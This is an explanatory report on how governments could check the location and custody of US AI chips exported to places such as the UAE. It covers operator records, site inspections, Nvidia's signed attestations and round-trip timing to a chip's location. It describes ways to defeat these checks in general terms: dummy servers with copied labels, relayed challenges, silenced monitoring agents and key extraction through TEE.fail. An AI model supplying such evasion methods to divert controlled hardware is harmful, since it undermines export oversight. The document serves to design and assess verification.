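# Combining operator custody with on-chip attestation and location verification for AI chips abroad

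## What a trusted operator abroad controls and reports

AI chips are processors built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the most capable ones, and the United States restricts where those chips may go. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers US export controls, requires licenses for many destinations and buyers, with China the main concern. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the purpose is to stop certain foreign actors from using computing power based on US technology to threaten US national security and foreign policy. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe the practical problem that after a chip leaves its exporter's hands, the new holder can resell it, move it or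 wire it into a larger cluster. Diversion means moving chips to a place or holder that the export authorization does not allow.

The US government lets large numbers of advanced chips go abroad when it trusts the company that will run the data center. Under this arrangement, called operator custody, the company, usually a US cloud firm such as Microsoft or Oracle, holds the chips, controls access to them and reports on them to the licensing government. Researchers have proposed adding evidence from the chips themselves, which can sign statements about their own identity and answer timed challenges that put an upper limit on their distance. How much this evidence would add depends on what the operator already controls and records, and on who checks those records.

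### Who holds what

Some data center companies buy directly from a chip maker such as Nvidia or AMD. Others buy from server builders such as Super Micro or Dell, or from resellers supplied by a few large distributors. The exporter sends the hardware abroad and answers to BIS for the shipment. The operator runs the data center, often in a building owned by a landlord or local partner. Customers rent the computing power, mostly over a network and often from another country. The host state is the country where the data center is located, and its law applies there. BIS grants the authorization and can send people to inspect the site.

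When people say a company "has" chips abroad, they may mean that it owns the chips, owns the building, runs the site day to day, or uses the computing power remotely. Different parties can hold these roles.

The company that runs the chips can be separate from both the data center's developer and the chips' users, as at Microsoft's sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports on a visit by American researchers in late 2024. Executives told them that G42, an Emirati AI company, and its data center developer Khazna were building three facilities for Microsoft, of 30, 30 and 100 megawatts. As of 2021, G42 owned 60 percent of Khazna and the state-owned telecom company e& owned the rest. The researchers' estimates for the three facilities add up to 80,000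 to 90,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Microsoft exports the chips and runs its Azure cloud service on them. The users are to be Emirati government bodies, regulated industries and G42's own companies, including a health business that had collected about 700,000 DNA samples for a national genome project.

The parties are also tied to one another. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*. G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. The tenant is therefore an investor in its landlord's parent company, and a senior official of the host state chairs that parent. These ties are not improper, but they make the landlord a weaker check on its tenant than one with separate interests might be. An outside government should not count the operator,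 the landlord and the host state as three independent witnesses.

A trusted operator can also be a non-American firm. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) allows eight named US companies and their subsidiaries to receive advanced chips in the UAE without a license. It allows G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 to do the same until April 6, 2027. Restrictions on particular end uses and end users still apply to all of them.

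### Custody from the loading dock to the scrap heap

Several companies create the first records of a shipment. Before it leaves, the exporter or its freight forwarder files the details electronically with the US government and receives a transaction number. The carrier issues an air waybill or a bill of lading. At the destination, warehouse staff log what arrived in a receiving report, ideally by serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest tracing a random sample of chips through these documents and checking them against the license and the invoice. They rate this check low in effectiveness, since people can forge documents and hide behind corporate structures. Still, a false entry about the shipment has to match other companies' records up to the point of delivery, after which the operator writes nearly all the records itself.

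Technicians then install the servers in racks, connect them to power, cooling and the network, and record each server's serial number, hall, row and slot in an asset database. The database is the source for a rack map, which an inspector will later want to carry through the building.

Badge readers, cameras and guards produce entry logs and footage. The operator may keep these records for the server halls, while the landlord's guards keep those for the gate. G42 gave the visiting researchers documents on the controls at its data centers. According to CSIS's summary, these cover personnel and campus security, conformity inspections, record retention, a duty to notify BIS of noncompliance, and more than 100 controls that G42 voluntarily adopted from a catalogue by the US standards agency NIST. Many of the controls looked to the researchers like ordinary commercial practice. Without more detail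 on how G42 had implemented them, the researchers could not say whether the controls would stop a state attacker.

Maintenance matters because it gives chips a legitimate reason to leave. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common type of AI chip) at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, a hall of 50,000 to 60,000 chips would send out about 225 to 270 a year. The operator writes both records of each departure, the repair ticket and the change in the spares inventory. If the failed unit goes back to the maker under warranty, the maker also records the return, and a verifier (whoever checks the evidence, whether BIS, the chip maker or an independent auditor) can compare that record with the operator's.

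Know-your-customer (KYC) screening produces a record of the customer's legal name and registration, owners and their shares, directors, and intended use, along with a check of all these against government lists of restricted parties. The operator's compliance staff gather this information largely from the customer and from business registries. Exporters have had reason to want copies since November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects an exporter to keep records of a foreign data center's customer checks, and treats a refusal to supply enough information as a red flag.

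After screening comes use, and here the operator holds allocation logs, bills and usage metrics. An auditor can turn them into a total for each customer with a formula that Avellar and Grunewald give:

*compute = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of accelerators*

Suppose a customer rents 1,000 chips for 30 days, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, and keeps them 40 percent busy. That comes to about 10^24 operations, a substantial amount of AI training. The operator supplies every number in that calculation except the chip's rated peak. Reporting 20 percent utilization instead would halve the customer's reported total, and an auditor with only the operator's logs would struggle to notice. Power readings and billing records provide some cross-check, but the operator keeps those too.

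BIS receives surprisingly little of this information. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's own records, from license applications and export filings, show cumulative shipments, and that its general recordkeeping rule does not cover inventory logs. The Data Center Validated End-User authorization did require inventory logs and twice-yearly reports, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) report that the November 2026 rule removed that authorization. Individual approvals can carry their own terms. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved sales of the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors each to G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, contingent on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Smith likewise described the conditions on Microsoft's approvals as very strict.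 People familiar with the G42 and Humain approvals declined to elaborate on the security conditions, so outsiders cannot tell how often those companies report or whether they list individual chips.

An inspection is the first point after the loading dock at which someone other than the operator records information about the chips. In the procedure that Avellar and Grunewald describe, the company first hands over its license, end-use statement, serial-number inventory, rack map and receiving logs. Inspectors from BIS, or from an accredited auditor if BIS ever sets up an accreditation system, then check a random sample of serial numbers in the hall, take photographs and file a report. They write the report themselves, but the list they bring to the inspection comes mostly from the operator.

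Disposal has drawn the least attention of all these steps. An operator can resell a retired chip, return it or have it destroyed. Resale is itself a transfer that may need authorization. If the chip is destroyed, the operator or its recycling contractor issues a certificate. War can also put chips out of service unexpectedly. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes Iranian drone strikes on March 1, 2026 that damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East. The strikes caused structural damage and interrupted power, and fire suppression systems released water. After an event like that, only the operator is well placed to know how many chips it has written off.

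### What custody does well

Operator custody is best compared with selling the chips outright. Under current rules, Nvidia and the server builders aren't responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller passes chips on, unless they know that the buyer intends to divert them. A seller must inquire when a transaction shows warning signs, and may not deliberately avoid information. But once the hardware has changed hands a few times, tracing it means going through foreign companies. BIS holds that "the law follows the goods" and can fine a foreign reseller on its own authority. A criminal case is slower because it requires a Justice Department indictment and then an extradition.

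Custody keeps the chips with a company whose assets, executives and prospects of future licenses are all within reach of US law. Microsoft has not resold the hardware, so it cannot plausibly claim that a buyer lost track of it. It also has commercial reasons to keep the chips. In October 2024 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that demand for Microsoft's own services was so strong that it was turning away customers who wanted raw GPUs for training. A company that short of computing power gains little by letting a few hundred processors be diverted.

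A trusted operator also keeps physical control of the chips. A buyer who owns chips can move them at any time, whereas a cloud customer never handles them, and anyone stealing one would have to get into a guarded hall, open a server and carry the part past the gate. Custody also lets the operator monitor its customers continuously and suspend an account the same day. Microsoft's deal with G42 reportedly bars G42 from using Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance and requires it to ask Microsoft before sharing the technology with other governments or militaries. Such promises would offer little assurance if the customer held the hardware itself.

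The operator has a limited view of workloads. Core42's software on top of Microsoft's Azure encrypts the data passing through it, so that a foreign government with legal power over Microsoft could obtain the data but not read it. The Emiratis want this for reasons of sovereignty. The encryption presumably also hides at least some of the content from Microsoft's own staff. Microsoft would still know who rents the machines, how many and for how long, but it would know much less about what they compute.

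### The operator as its own witness

All of these strengths discourage the operator from lying, but they do much less to expose a lie. The serial-number log, rack map, badge records, repair tickets, customer files and usage totals all come from the operator, or from a landlord or customer with reasons to keep the operator happy. Avellar and Grunewald concede that most of the near-term checks they propose rely to some degree on trusting the exporter or the chip owner, who could in principle falsify the material. An honest company can also unknowingly submit false reports if the employee who writes the log is stealing the chips.

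The specialist researchers who went to the UAE toured a 21-megawatt data center that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft, questioned executives of both companies and read the documents they received. They found the security claims plausible and saw nothing to contradict them, but wrote that they could not fully verify the claims.

One answer is that the government can cheaply send someone to check the operator's reports. David Sacks, as White House AI czar, said in May 2025 that preventing diversion was not difficult, since all one had to do was "send someone to a datacenter and count the server racks". *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025) quotes the remark from Bloomberg and largely agrees with it. There is a good argument behind the remark, though critics tend to treat it as a throwaway line.

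Nvidia sells its newest processors in cabinets of 72, each weighing more than a ton and plumbed for liquid cooling. The 35,000 processors approved for G42 in November 2025 would fill fewer than 500 of these cabinets, and two people could walk past them all in an afternoon. A missing cabinet would leave a gap as wide as a wardrobe, so nobody could remove one unnoticed.

Sampling extends the argument to individual chips. If 1 percent of the 50,000 chips in a hall (500 chips) are missing, an inspector who picks 300 serial numbers at random and asks to see each chip has about a 95 percent chance of finding that at least one is missing (1 − 0.99^300). If she comes unannounced, as Patel and colleagues recommend, nobody has time to borrow chips from elsewhere to fill the slots. Even without a proper list, a building too small to hold the declared number of chips is evidence of a violation.

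Patel and colleagues also argue that visits are better than evidence from the chips, because a person on site is harder to fool. Nvidia had suggested software that reports a chip's location to the company, but Patel and colleagues think anyone with physical access could easily make it report the wrong place. They also think the worry about diversion through the UAE is overplayed, because US cloud companies, or firms closely linked to them, will operate most of the chips. Avellar and Grunewald worry more about smuggling, but they also give on-site inspection their top rating for effectiveness.

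So the case for custody plus visits is strong when the danger is that a large share of the chips will disappear from a known site, but it weakens quickly for other dangers.

If 50 chips are missing instead of 500, the same sample of 300 has only about a 26 percent chance of including a missing one. Not every chip is in a one-ton cabinet, and Brookings notes that standalone H100 and H200 processors are portable enough to smuggle. An inspector counting racks would not notice if a few processors had been taken out of servers that were still in place. A serial number on a label also doesn't prove much about what is behind it. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors allege that smugglers passed an inspection with dummy servers that had the right stickers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test that the equipment runs, which takes longer than counting.

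Visits are also scarce. Avellar and Grunewald call them labor-intensive and costly, best kept for high-risk exports, and they describe BIS as short of money and working with outdated technology. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE, but that one post handles everything from drone parts to chips. Some weeks, as in March 2026, nobody can safely visit at all. Between visits, the government relies on the operator's reports.

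Nuclear inspection shows the risk of relying on site visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency's early system relied heavily on routine checks at particular facilities, which Avellar and Grunewald say contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's clandestine weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to draw on a much wider range of information about each state. For AI chips, even a perfect count at the Abu Dhabi site would not detect chips that never reached it.

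Finally, a rack count cannot detect remote use. Every chip can be in its assigned slot while a company barred from buying it rents it through an intermediary. CSIS made this point about the UAE in particular, and it had become official policy by November 2026. BIS (2026) announced new controls on remote access because data centers in third countries could let restricted parties use American computing power without importing any chips.

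A government that licenses chips abroad therefore needs answers to five questions, and evidence that settles one may be worthless for another.

1. **Which chips are these?** The verifier has to know that the unit in the slot is the same unit that left the United States, which no label can prove.
2. **How many are there?** The number that matters is today's, after repairs, write-offs and transfers. Export filings give only the number that shipped.
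3. **Where are they?** The answer has to hold between inspections as well as during them.
4. **Who uses them?** The name on the account may belong to a shell company, and the real user may never come near the host state.
5. **Who controls them?** Somebody holds the badges, the administrator passwords and the power supply. Today that may be an American company, and the host state could change it by force or by court order while every chip stays exactly where it was.

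## How a chip proves its identity and software state

Anyone can copy a serial-number label, and the smugglers in the 2026 indictment allegedly did. A recent data center GPU also contains a secret number that is much harder to copy, which it can use to sign statements about itself. An attestation is a signed statement that proves the chip's identity and reports the firmware and settings it is running. A verifier can check the statement without trusting the operator who passed it on. Nvidia's newest chips can already produce an attestation every day, and on November 30, 2026 the company announced that some of its foreign customers will have to take part in attestation.

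### Signatures and device keys

A digital signature relies on two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The signer uses a formula to compute the signature from the message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then use a second formula to check that the signature matches the message. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public key, so the signer can publish the public key and still be the only one able to sign. Web browsers use the same mathematics to check that a bank's site belongs to the bank.

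In an AI chip, the private half of the key pair is the device key, which is unique to that chip. The public half appears in a certificate, a small file in which the maker confirms, with its signature, that the key belongs to one of its chips. Nvidia puts a certificate into each data center GPU during manufacture, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), a Vietnamese article that draws on The Register. A verifier who has Nvidia's public key can therefore recognize a chip it has never encountered. The identity is tied to the silicon, so it stays the same when the chip is relabeled, moved to another server or transferred to a new owner.

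### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a verifier wants to know whether a GPU in Abu Dhabi is genuine and unmodified. A developer's post on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, gives the order of the attestation steps for the Hopper generation (the H100 and its relatives). Most of the detail comes from Nvidia's documents.

1. The verifier generates a long random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the server that holds the GPU.
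2. Nvidia's driver, the software on the server that manages the GPU, hands the request to a small processor inside the GPU.
3. That processor collects measurements, which are short fingerprints of the firmware and of certain hardware settings. Any change to the firmware changes its fingerprint. The GPU signs the measurements together with the nonce and returns the report.
4. The verifier obtains the GPU's certificate, confirms that Nvidia signed it, and asks Nvidia's status service whether the company has since revoked it.
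5. With the public key from the certificate, the verifier checks the signature on the report and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, which are the fingerprints that Nvidia's official software should produce.

The nonce prevents an operator from saving one good reply, selling the chip and sending in the saved copy every day for years. A random 256-bit nonce has about 10^77 possible values, so nobody can collect replies to all of them in advance.

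Nvidia produces reference values whenever it builds a version of the GPU's startup firmware, and publishes them. *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API*, a wiki page of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes a public service that offers reference values for GPU drivers, startup firmware, network cards and switches. Checking a chip's firmware against these values matters for export control because any limit that a license imposes through firmware is only as reliable as the proof that the firmware is still the original.

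Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes a status service that reports whether a device's certificate is "good", "revoked" or "unknown", and can give a reason for a revocation. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, a list of the results a verifier receives, shows that similar checks apply to the certificates behind the driver's reference values. Nvidia could revoke the certificate of a chip it knows was stolen. The chip's replies would then fail verification, but the chip would keep computing.

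A failed check isn't proof of tampering. Nvidia warned in an advisory that some Hopper GPUs can fail the check after a legitimate memory repair. The repair permanently switches off a faulty memory channel, which alters the physical measurements, and driver versions before r550.127.05 don't recognize the change.

### What a valid reply proves

A valid reply proves that some holder of this device key answered after the verifier sent its challenge, and that it reported this firmware state. This improves on custody alone because an operator's asset database can still list a GPU that has been destroyed or replaced with a dummy, but neither a destroyed GPU nor a dummy can sign a reply. The reply also identifies the chip, so a verifier with an outside list of exported chips can start counting the ones that respond.

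The chip's reply does not show where the chip is. A chip would sign the same report in Abu Dhabi or in Shenzhen, and if its new holder is working with the old operator, the operator can forward the challenges to it over the internet. Timing the reply can set an upper limit on the chip's distance, but that requires a separate measurement.

The reply also doesn't identify the owner, since the device key stays the same when the chip changes hands. It doesn't identify the customer either, because the measurements cover software that Nvidia supplies, and a customer's programs run on top of it without changing the fingerprints. If a hospital and a shell company fronting for a Chinese military laboratory rented the same GPU on alternate days, the verifier would receive matching reports.

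### Nvidia's fleet software

Nvidia developed its monitoring software under pressure from the White House and members of both parties in Congress, who wanted less smuggling, and from China's top cybersecurity regulator, which had questioned the company about possible backdoors, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. In December 2025, Nvidia presented the software as an optional service that data center operators would install themselves to keep their GPUs healthy.

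The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent collects data on power use, utilization, memory bandwidth, the condition of the links between chips, temperature problems, errors and software settings, and sends it to a dashboard on Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia says the software can read this information but can't change how a GPU is configured or runs. It also says its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. If that is right, Nvidia might notice a GPU in a country where it shouldn't be but would have no technical means of turning it off, as Jacobs points out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*.

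In May, Nvidia (2026) announced the general release of the service, which was free, named Fleet Intelligence, and by then included attestation. Once a day, or on demand, the agent collects signed measurements from each GPU and sends them to Nvidia's attestation service, which returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia offers this only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The GB300 processors approved for G42 and Humain would qualify because they are Blackwell chips. Fleet Intelligence also monitors Hopper chips, but without attestation, which is awkward because these include the easily carried H100 and H200. Hopper chips can sign attestations, so the limitation is in the fleet software, and Nvidia could presumably fix it.

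The chip may sign only part of the data. CafeF says the GPU signs the whole bundle, including power, temperature and network delay, but Nvidia mentions signatures only on the measurements used for the integrity check. According to Nvidia's notes on the agent's design, the rest comes from ordinary software on the operator's server. Nvidia is the better source on its own product, and its account implies that a utilization figure in Fleet Intelligence is no stronger evidence than the same figure in the operator's logs.

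The site name next to each machine also comes from the operator. The dashboard groups machines into "compute zones", and according to Nvidia's *Inventory* guide, the operator's agent supplies the zone when someone enrolls the machine. If it supplies none, the dashboard shows "Unassigned". The label "Abu Dhabi" therefore shows only where the person who typed it claims the machine is. Jacobs writes that the software can pinpoint where each GPU is operating, but a typed label can't establish that. In Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), an Nvidia official describes a more independent source of location information, the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. The official compared its precision with that of other internet-based location services.

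Participation was voluntary until the announcement of November 30, 2026. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia will make the tool mandatory for non-US "neoclouds", companies that rent out GPU capacity, and that the records are used in BIS audits. Nvidia said the service already covered more than 100,000 GPUs and that the company would keep checking customers' sites in person. Richard Rudometkin, whose company is an Nvidia partner that sells servers in Malaysia, said it would adopt the tool "by all means" if doing so helped customers get approved (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

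However, the requirement would not cover Microsoft and Oracle, because they are American, though it would probably cover G42's cloud subsidiary Core42. The companies whose custody most often justifies an export therefore remain free to decline. They may well run equivalent checks internally, but those would have the same weakness as the operator's other records.

### The reply's route through the operator's server

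Every reply travels through equipment the operator controls. It goes from the GPU to the driver, then to Nvidia's agent on the same server, then across the operator's network and out to the internet. The operator's administrators can withhold the challenge from the GPU, or block or delay the reply. They can't change the reply's contents, because the signature would no longer match, and they can't sign a new reply without the device key.

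An operator can stop the replies with a single command. According to Nvidia's *Usage* guide, the command deletes the agent's credentials, and the machine then sends Nvidia no data until someone enrolls it again. The guide suggests using the command when retiring a machine, switching to a different service or fixing a login problem. But to Nvidia, a retired server looks the same as one that has been stolen and switched off, because both stop reporting.

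A valid reply therefore counts in the operator's favor, but a missing reply doesn't count against it unless a rule makes it count. Without such a rule, a dishonest operator doesn't need to forge a reply, because it can disconnect the agent and blame the firewall. Making the software mandatory doesn't solve this on its own. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia has not disclosed specific enforcement procedures or penalties for companies that fail to comply. Its contracts may contain some, but penalties deter operators better when operators know about them.

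A rule on chips that stop responding would need some tolerance. Routine repairs alone take a GPU out of a large hall every day or two, and restarts, cable faults and network changes disconnect many more for a few hours. The verifier might let a chip miss several daily checks, then ask the operator for an explanation, and then treat the chip as missing until an inspector finds it or the maker's warranty department confirms receiving it. If too many chips stay missing, BIS could hold up the operator's next shipment. BIS already treats a refusal to share customer information as a red flag, and treating unexplained silence the same way would be a modest extension. A harsher option would be to make the chips depend on a permission that expires, so that an operator who cuts them off from the verifier eventually loses computing power.

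### Who does the checking

The operator can run the whole exchange itself, and a careful operator would, because daily checks could reveal that a technician had swapped a GPU or that an intruder had altered its firmware. But an outside government that receives only the operator's record of a "pass" has to trust the operator. Fleet Intelligence lets customers download reports with each GPU's integrity status. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* lists CSV as a format for the inventory report, and anyone can edit a CSV file. The customer also decides how long the service keeps its data (the default is 365 days). If BIS wants to rely on these results, it should get them directly from Nvidia, or obtain the original signed reports and check them again.

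Nvidia is the best equipped to act as verifier. It issued the certificates, wrote the firmware and runs the services that check both, and it can compare the replies with its own sales and warranty records. But it also sells the chips, so it would be reporting on its own customers. It announced the new requirement a day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face Congress over reports that Nvidia's most advanced chips had reached China. None of this suggests that Nvidia would falsify a result, but a government relying on it would be depending on a second company with a stake in the outcome. That would still be harder to corrupt than an arrangement relying on one company, because the two have different interests.

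BIS could run its own verifier, choose the nonces and check the signatures, because Nvidia makes the reference values and certificate status available to outsiders. The operator could then interfere only by not responding. BIS would still have to trust that Nvidia had issued certificates only to real chips. The practical problems are harder. BIS has little money to spare for such a system, and a host state might object to thousands of machines on its territory sending daily reports to the US government.

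An independent auditor hired to reassure BIS is an attractive compromise, provided it checks the signatures and measurements itself. Intel runs a commercial attestation service that can cover a server's processor and its Nvidia GPUs together. According to Intel's documentation, the service checks the processor itself but forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia and includes Nvidia's answer in the result. If Nvidia's service is unavailable, Intel's returns an error. A customer might think that both companies had examined the GPU when only Nvidia had.

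### Stolen keys and what custody protects

All of this assumes that the device key stays inside the chip. Researchers have shown that people with physical access to a server can extract comparable keys from its main processor.

Confidential computing keeps a customer's data encrypted and inaccessible even to the company that owns the server. Intel and AMD build it into their server processors, which hold attestation keys and use them to prove to a distant customer that a protected area on the chip is genuine. Nvidia extended the technique to GPUs with the Hopper generation, as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains. A GPU in this mode works with a protected area on the server's Intel or AMD processor, so the customer has to trust both chips.

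In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack, TEE.fail. The Hacker News (2025) reports that they extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, including, in some cases, attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. The attack required physical access to the server and, according to SC Media, only cheap off-the-shelf electronics. With the stolen keys, the researchers could run AI workloads on Nvidia GPUs without the promised protection. They told SecurityWeek that their attack "also breaks GPU attestation".

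The attack extracted keys from Intel and AMD processors, not from Nvidia's GPUs. A distant customer can no longer be sure that a GPU is working alongside a protected processor, but the attack doesn't let anyone forge the GPU's own signature. It therefore does fairly little harm to a verifier that checks only a GPU's identity and firmware state, as Fleet Intelligence does. According to Nvidia's installation notes, Fleet Intelligence's attestation is limited to machines outside confidential-computing mode. The damage is greater for any scheme that relies on protected server software to report truthfully about customers or their workloads, because a stolen processor key could make unprotected software pass as protected.

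Intel and AMD published advisories, but SC Media reports that neither plans to issue a fix. OffSeq's *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack Extracts Secrets from Intel and AMD* reports that both companies consider such physical attacks outside the threats they design against, and that there is no known use of the attack outside research. Their position makes sense for most buyers. A bank renting servers worries about hackers and nosy administrators, and it can usually rely on the data center's owner to keep people with tools away from the machines. Export regulators can't assume this, because the data center's operator may be the party they suspect.

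Custody and chip evidence therefore depend on each other. The guards, badge readers and cameras that protect the chips from theft also protect the keys inside them from extraction. While the operator is honest, a thief must find time alone with an open server to extract a key, so attestation is strong evidence against a technician who edits the asset database or a contractor who swaps in a dummy. If the operator turns adversary, for money or under pressure from the host state, the guards no longer protect the keys, and attackers can work on a chip for as long as they need. Chip evidence is weakest in this case, which is also when the verifier has the least other evidence.

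Device keys still make large-scale cheating harder. Each key belongs to one GPU, so an operator who wanted to sell 500 GPUs and fake their responses from the old site would have to extract 500 keys, whereas entering 500 false records in an asset database would take an afternoon. TEE.fail did not show that a device key can be extracted from a current Nvidia GPU. A dishonest operator would probably stop responding and make excuses long before it tried to extract a key, so the verifier needs to decide in advance how much silence it will accept.

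## How response times limit where a chip can be

A chip smuggled from Abu Dhabi to Shenzhen can still pass attestation if an accomplice forwards the challenges to it. But the two cities are about 6,000 km apart, and nothing travels faster than light, so forwarding would add at least 40 milliseconds (ms) to each reply. Delay-based location verification uses this limit. A trusted computer at a known location times the chip's signed reply and calculates the chip's maximum possible distance.

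### Why satellite positioning falls short

A phone calculates its position from the arrival times of satellite signals, and in good conditions GPS is accurate to about 3 meters. GPS works badly inside a data center. Mulligan (2025), in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, notes that the signals often can't get through the walls. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adds that the metal and radio interference inside make reception worse. An operator could put an antenna on the roof, but someone would still have to confirm that the chips were in the building below.

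GPS signals are also easy to fake. Civilian GPS has no encryption, so a nearby transmitter can imitate the satellites. IAPS cites one experiment that did this for about $200, and a 2013 demonstration in which University of Texas researchers steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting the change. Methods that rely on internet addresses or nearby Wi-Fi networks are no safer, and one researcher fooled such a system for less than $120. The party with the strongest motive to fake an export-controlled chip's location signal may also control the building that houses the chip.

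Newer satellite services may narrow the gap. Europe's Galileo system can authenticate its signals, and Iridium says its small positioning chip receives authenticated signals indoors, according to Location Business News' *Weekly Product News 128*. Either would require extra equipment at the site.

### From a round trip to a distance

The trusted computer that sends the timed challenges is called a landmark server. One check has five steps.

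1. The landmark sends the chip a new random number, as in attestation, and starts its clock.
2. The server that holds the GPU passes the number to it, and the GPU signs it with its device key.
3. The signed reply travels back over the internet, and the landmark stops its clock when the reply arrives.
4. The landmark checks the signature against the chip's certificate.
5. The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance.

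The conversion is

*d ≤ v × RTT / 2*

where *d* is the distance from the landmark to the chip, *v* is the speed of the signal, and RTT is the round-trip time, from sending the challenge to receiving the reply. The division by two is there because the signal has to cover the distance twice.

Suppose the round trip takes 4 ms. Light in optical fiber travels at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per ms, so the chip is at most 200 × 4 / 2 = 400 km from the landmark. In a vacuum light travels at about 300,000 km per second, which gives a limit of 600 km. These are only upper limits, because a chip next door to the landmark could also take 4 ms to respond over a slow connection.

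The landmark uses its own clock, so no clock in the operator's building has to be accurate. In some designs, the chip instead times its messages to servers it knows. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* warns that the owner of a private data center could then impersonate those servers, unless the chip authenticates their messages.

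The distance limit depends on the signal speed the verifier assumes. IAPS gives an example with real internet delays, in which a Japanese company registers a chip in Tokyo and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. A message from Tokyo to Osaka takes 4.665 ms one way, so at fiber speed the chip is within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. If the company has secretly resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the message takes 24.24 ms. The limit is then 4,848 km, so the verifier can't rule out China.

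At vacuum speed, however, the limit for the honest chip in Tokyo grows to 1,400 km. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so the verifier could no longer clear a chip that had never left Japan. IAPS expects the vacuum limit might fail to clear honest chips more than half the time. The fiber limit is more practical, but it assumes that nobody has a faster connection than fiber.

A verifier can also use the distance to the border to set the slowest reply it should accept, as the forum post *AI Compute Governance* proposes. If forbidden territory begins 2,000 km from the landmark, a reply in under 20 ms shows that the chip is outside that territory, assuming signals travel no faster than light in fiber. The limit falls to about 13 ms if signals could travel at the speed of light in a vacuum.

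### The time the chip takes to sign

The Tokyo figures are for messages between ordinary servers. In a real check, the response time measured by the landmark also includes the time the GPU takes to sign, and each millisecond of signing adds 100 km to the distance limit at fiber speed. If signing took 20 ms, the verifier could establish only that the chip was within about 2,000 km of the landmark, even if both were in the same building.

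Nvidia doesn't appear to have published how long its GPUs take to sign. The cloud company io.net's *Confidential Compute Attestation Guide* puts a whole attestation run at roughly 30 to 60 seconds, but that includes downloading certificates and reference values. In 30 seconds, a signal in fiber could travel 3 million km and back, so a location check has to time a much shorter exchange.

If the verifier knows the shortest possible signing time, it can subtract that from the round trip. This is safe only if nobody can sign faster. A smuggler who had copied the device key to a faster computer would be able to reply sooner, which would make the chip seem closer than it was.

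Another approach is to check the chip's identity first and then time a series of quick messages. In an unsigned design memo based on interviews with seven academics, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, each landmark typically sends 20 messages and keeps the fastest round trip, since congestion can only slow a message down. But a GPU has no internet connection of its own and relies on the server's main processor, the CPU. If the CPU answers the quick messages itself, the landmark measures the distance to the CPU, and the GPU could be in another country, having signed once at the start. The memo therefore requires that the CPU only relay messages the GPU has signed, which brings the signing time back into the measurement. Newer products that package the CPU and GPU together ease the problem, because the two can't be far apart.

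### Several landmarks

One landmark places the chip somewhere inside a circle on the map. A second landmark gives another circle, and the chip has to be where the two overlap. *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a white paper from GeoComply, which sells location checks, explains that each further landmark can shrink the overlap. Landmarks in different directions help most, since two in the same city give nearly the same circle.

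Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path, which makes the circles larger than necessary. IAPS found that an average round trip from Seoul to Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than one from Seoul to Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. Designers try to correct for such detours by measuring delays between landmarks. Because they know how far apart the landmarks are, they can work out how delay relates to distance in each region and draw tighter circles. But the tighter circles depend on past internet traffic rather than on the speed of light alone, so an unusually fast connection can produce a wrong answer.

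Published results are encouraging where there are many landmarks. The design memo cites a 2022 study by Kohls and Diaz that used 80 landmarks and had a median error under 100 km in Europe. The memo also reports similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks.

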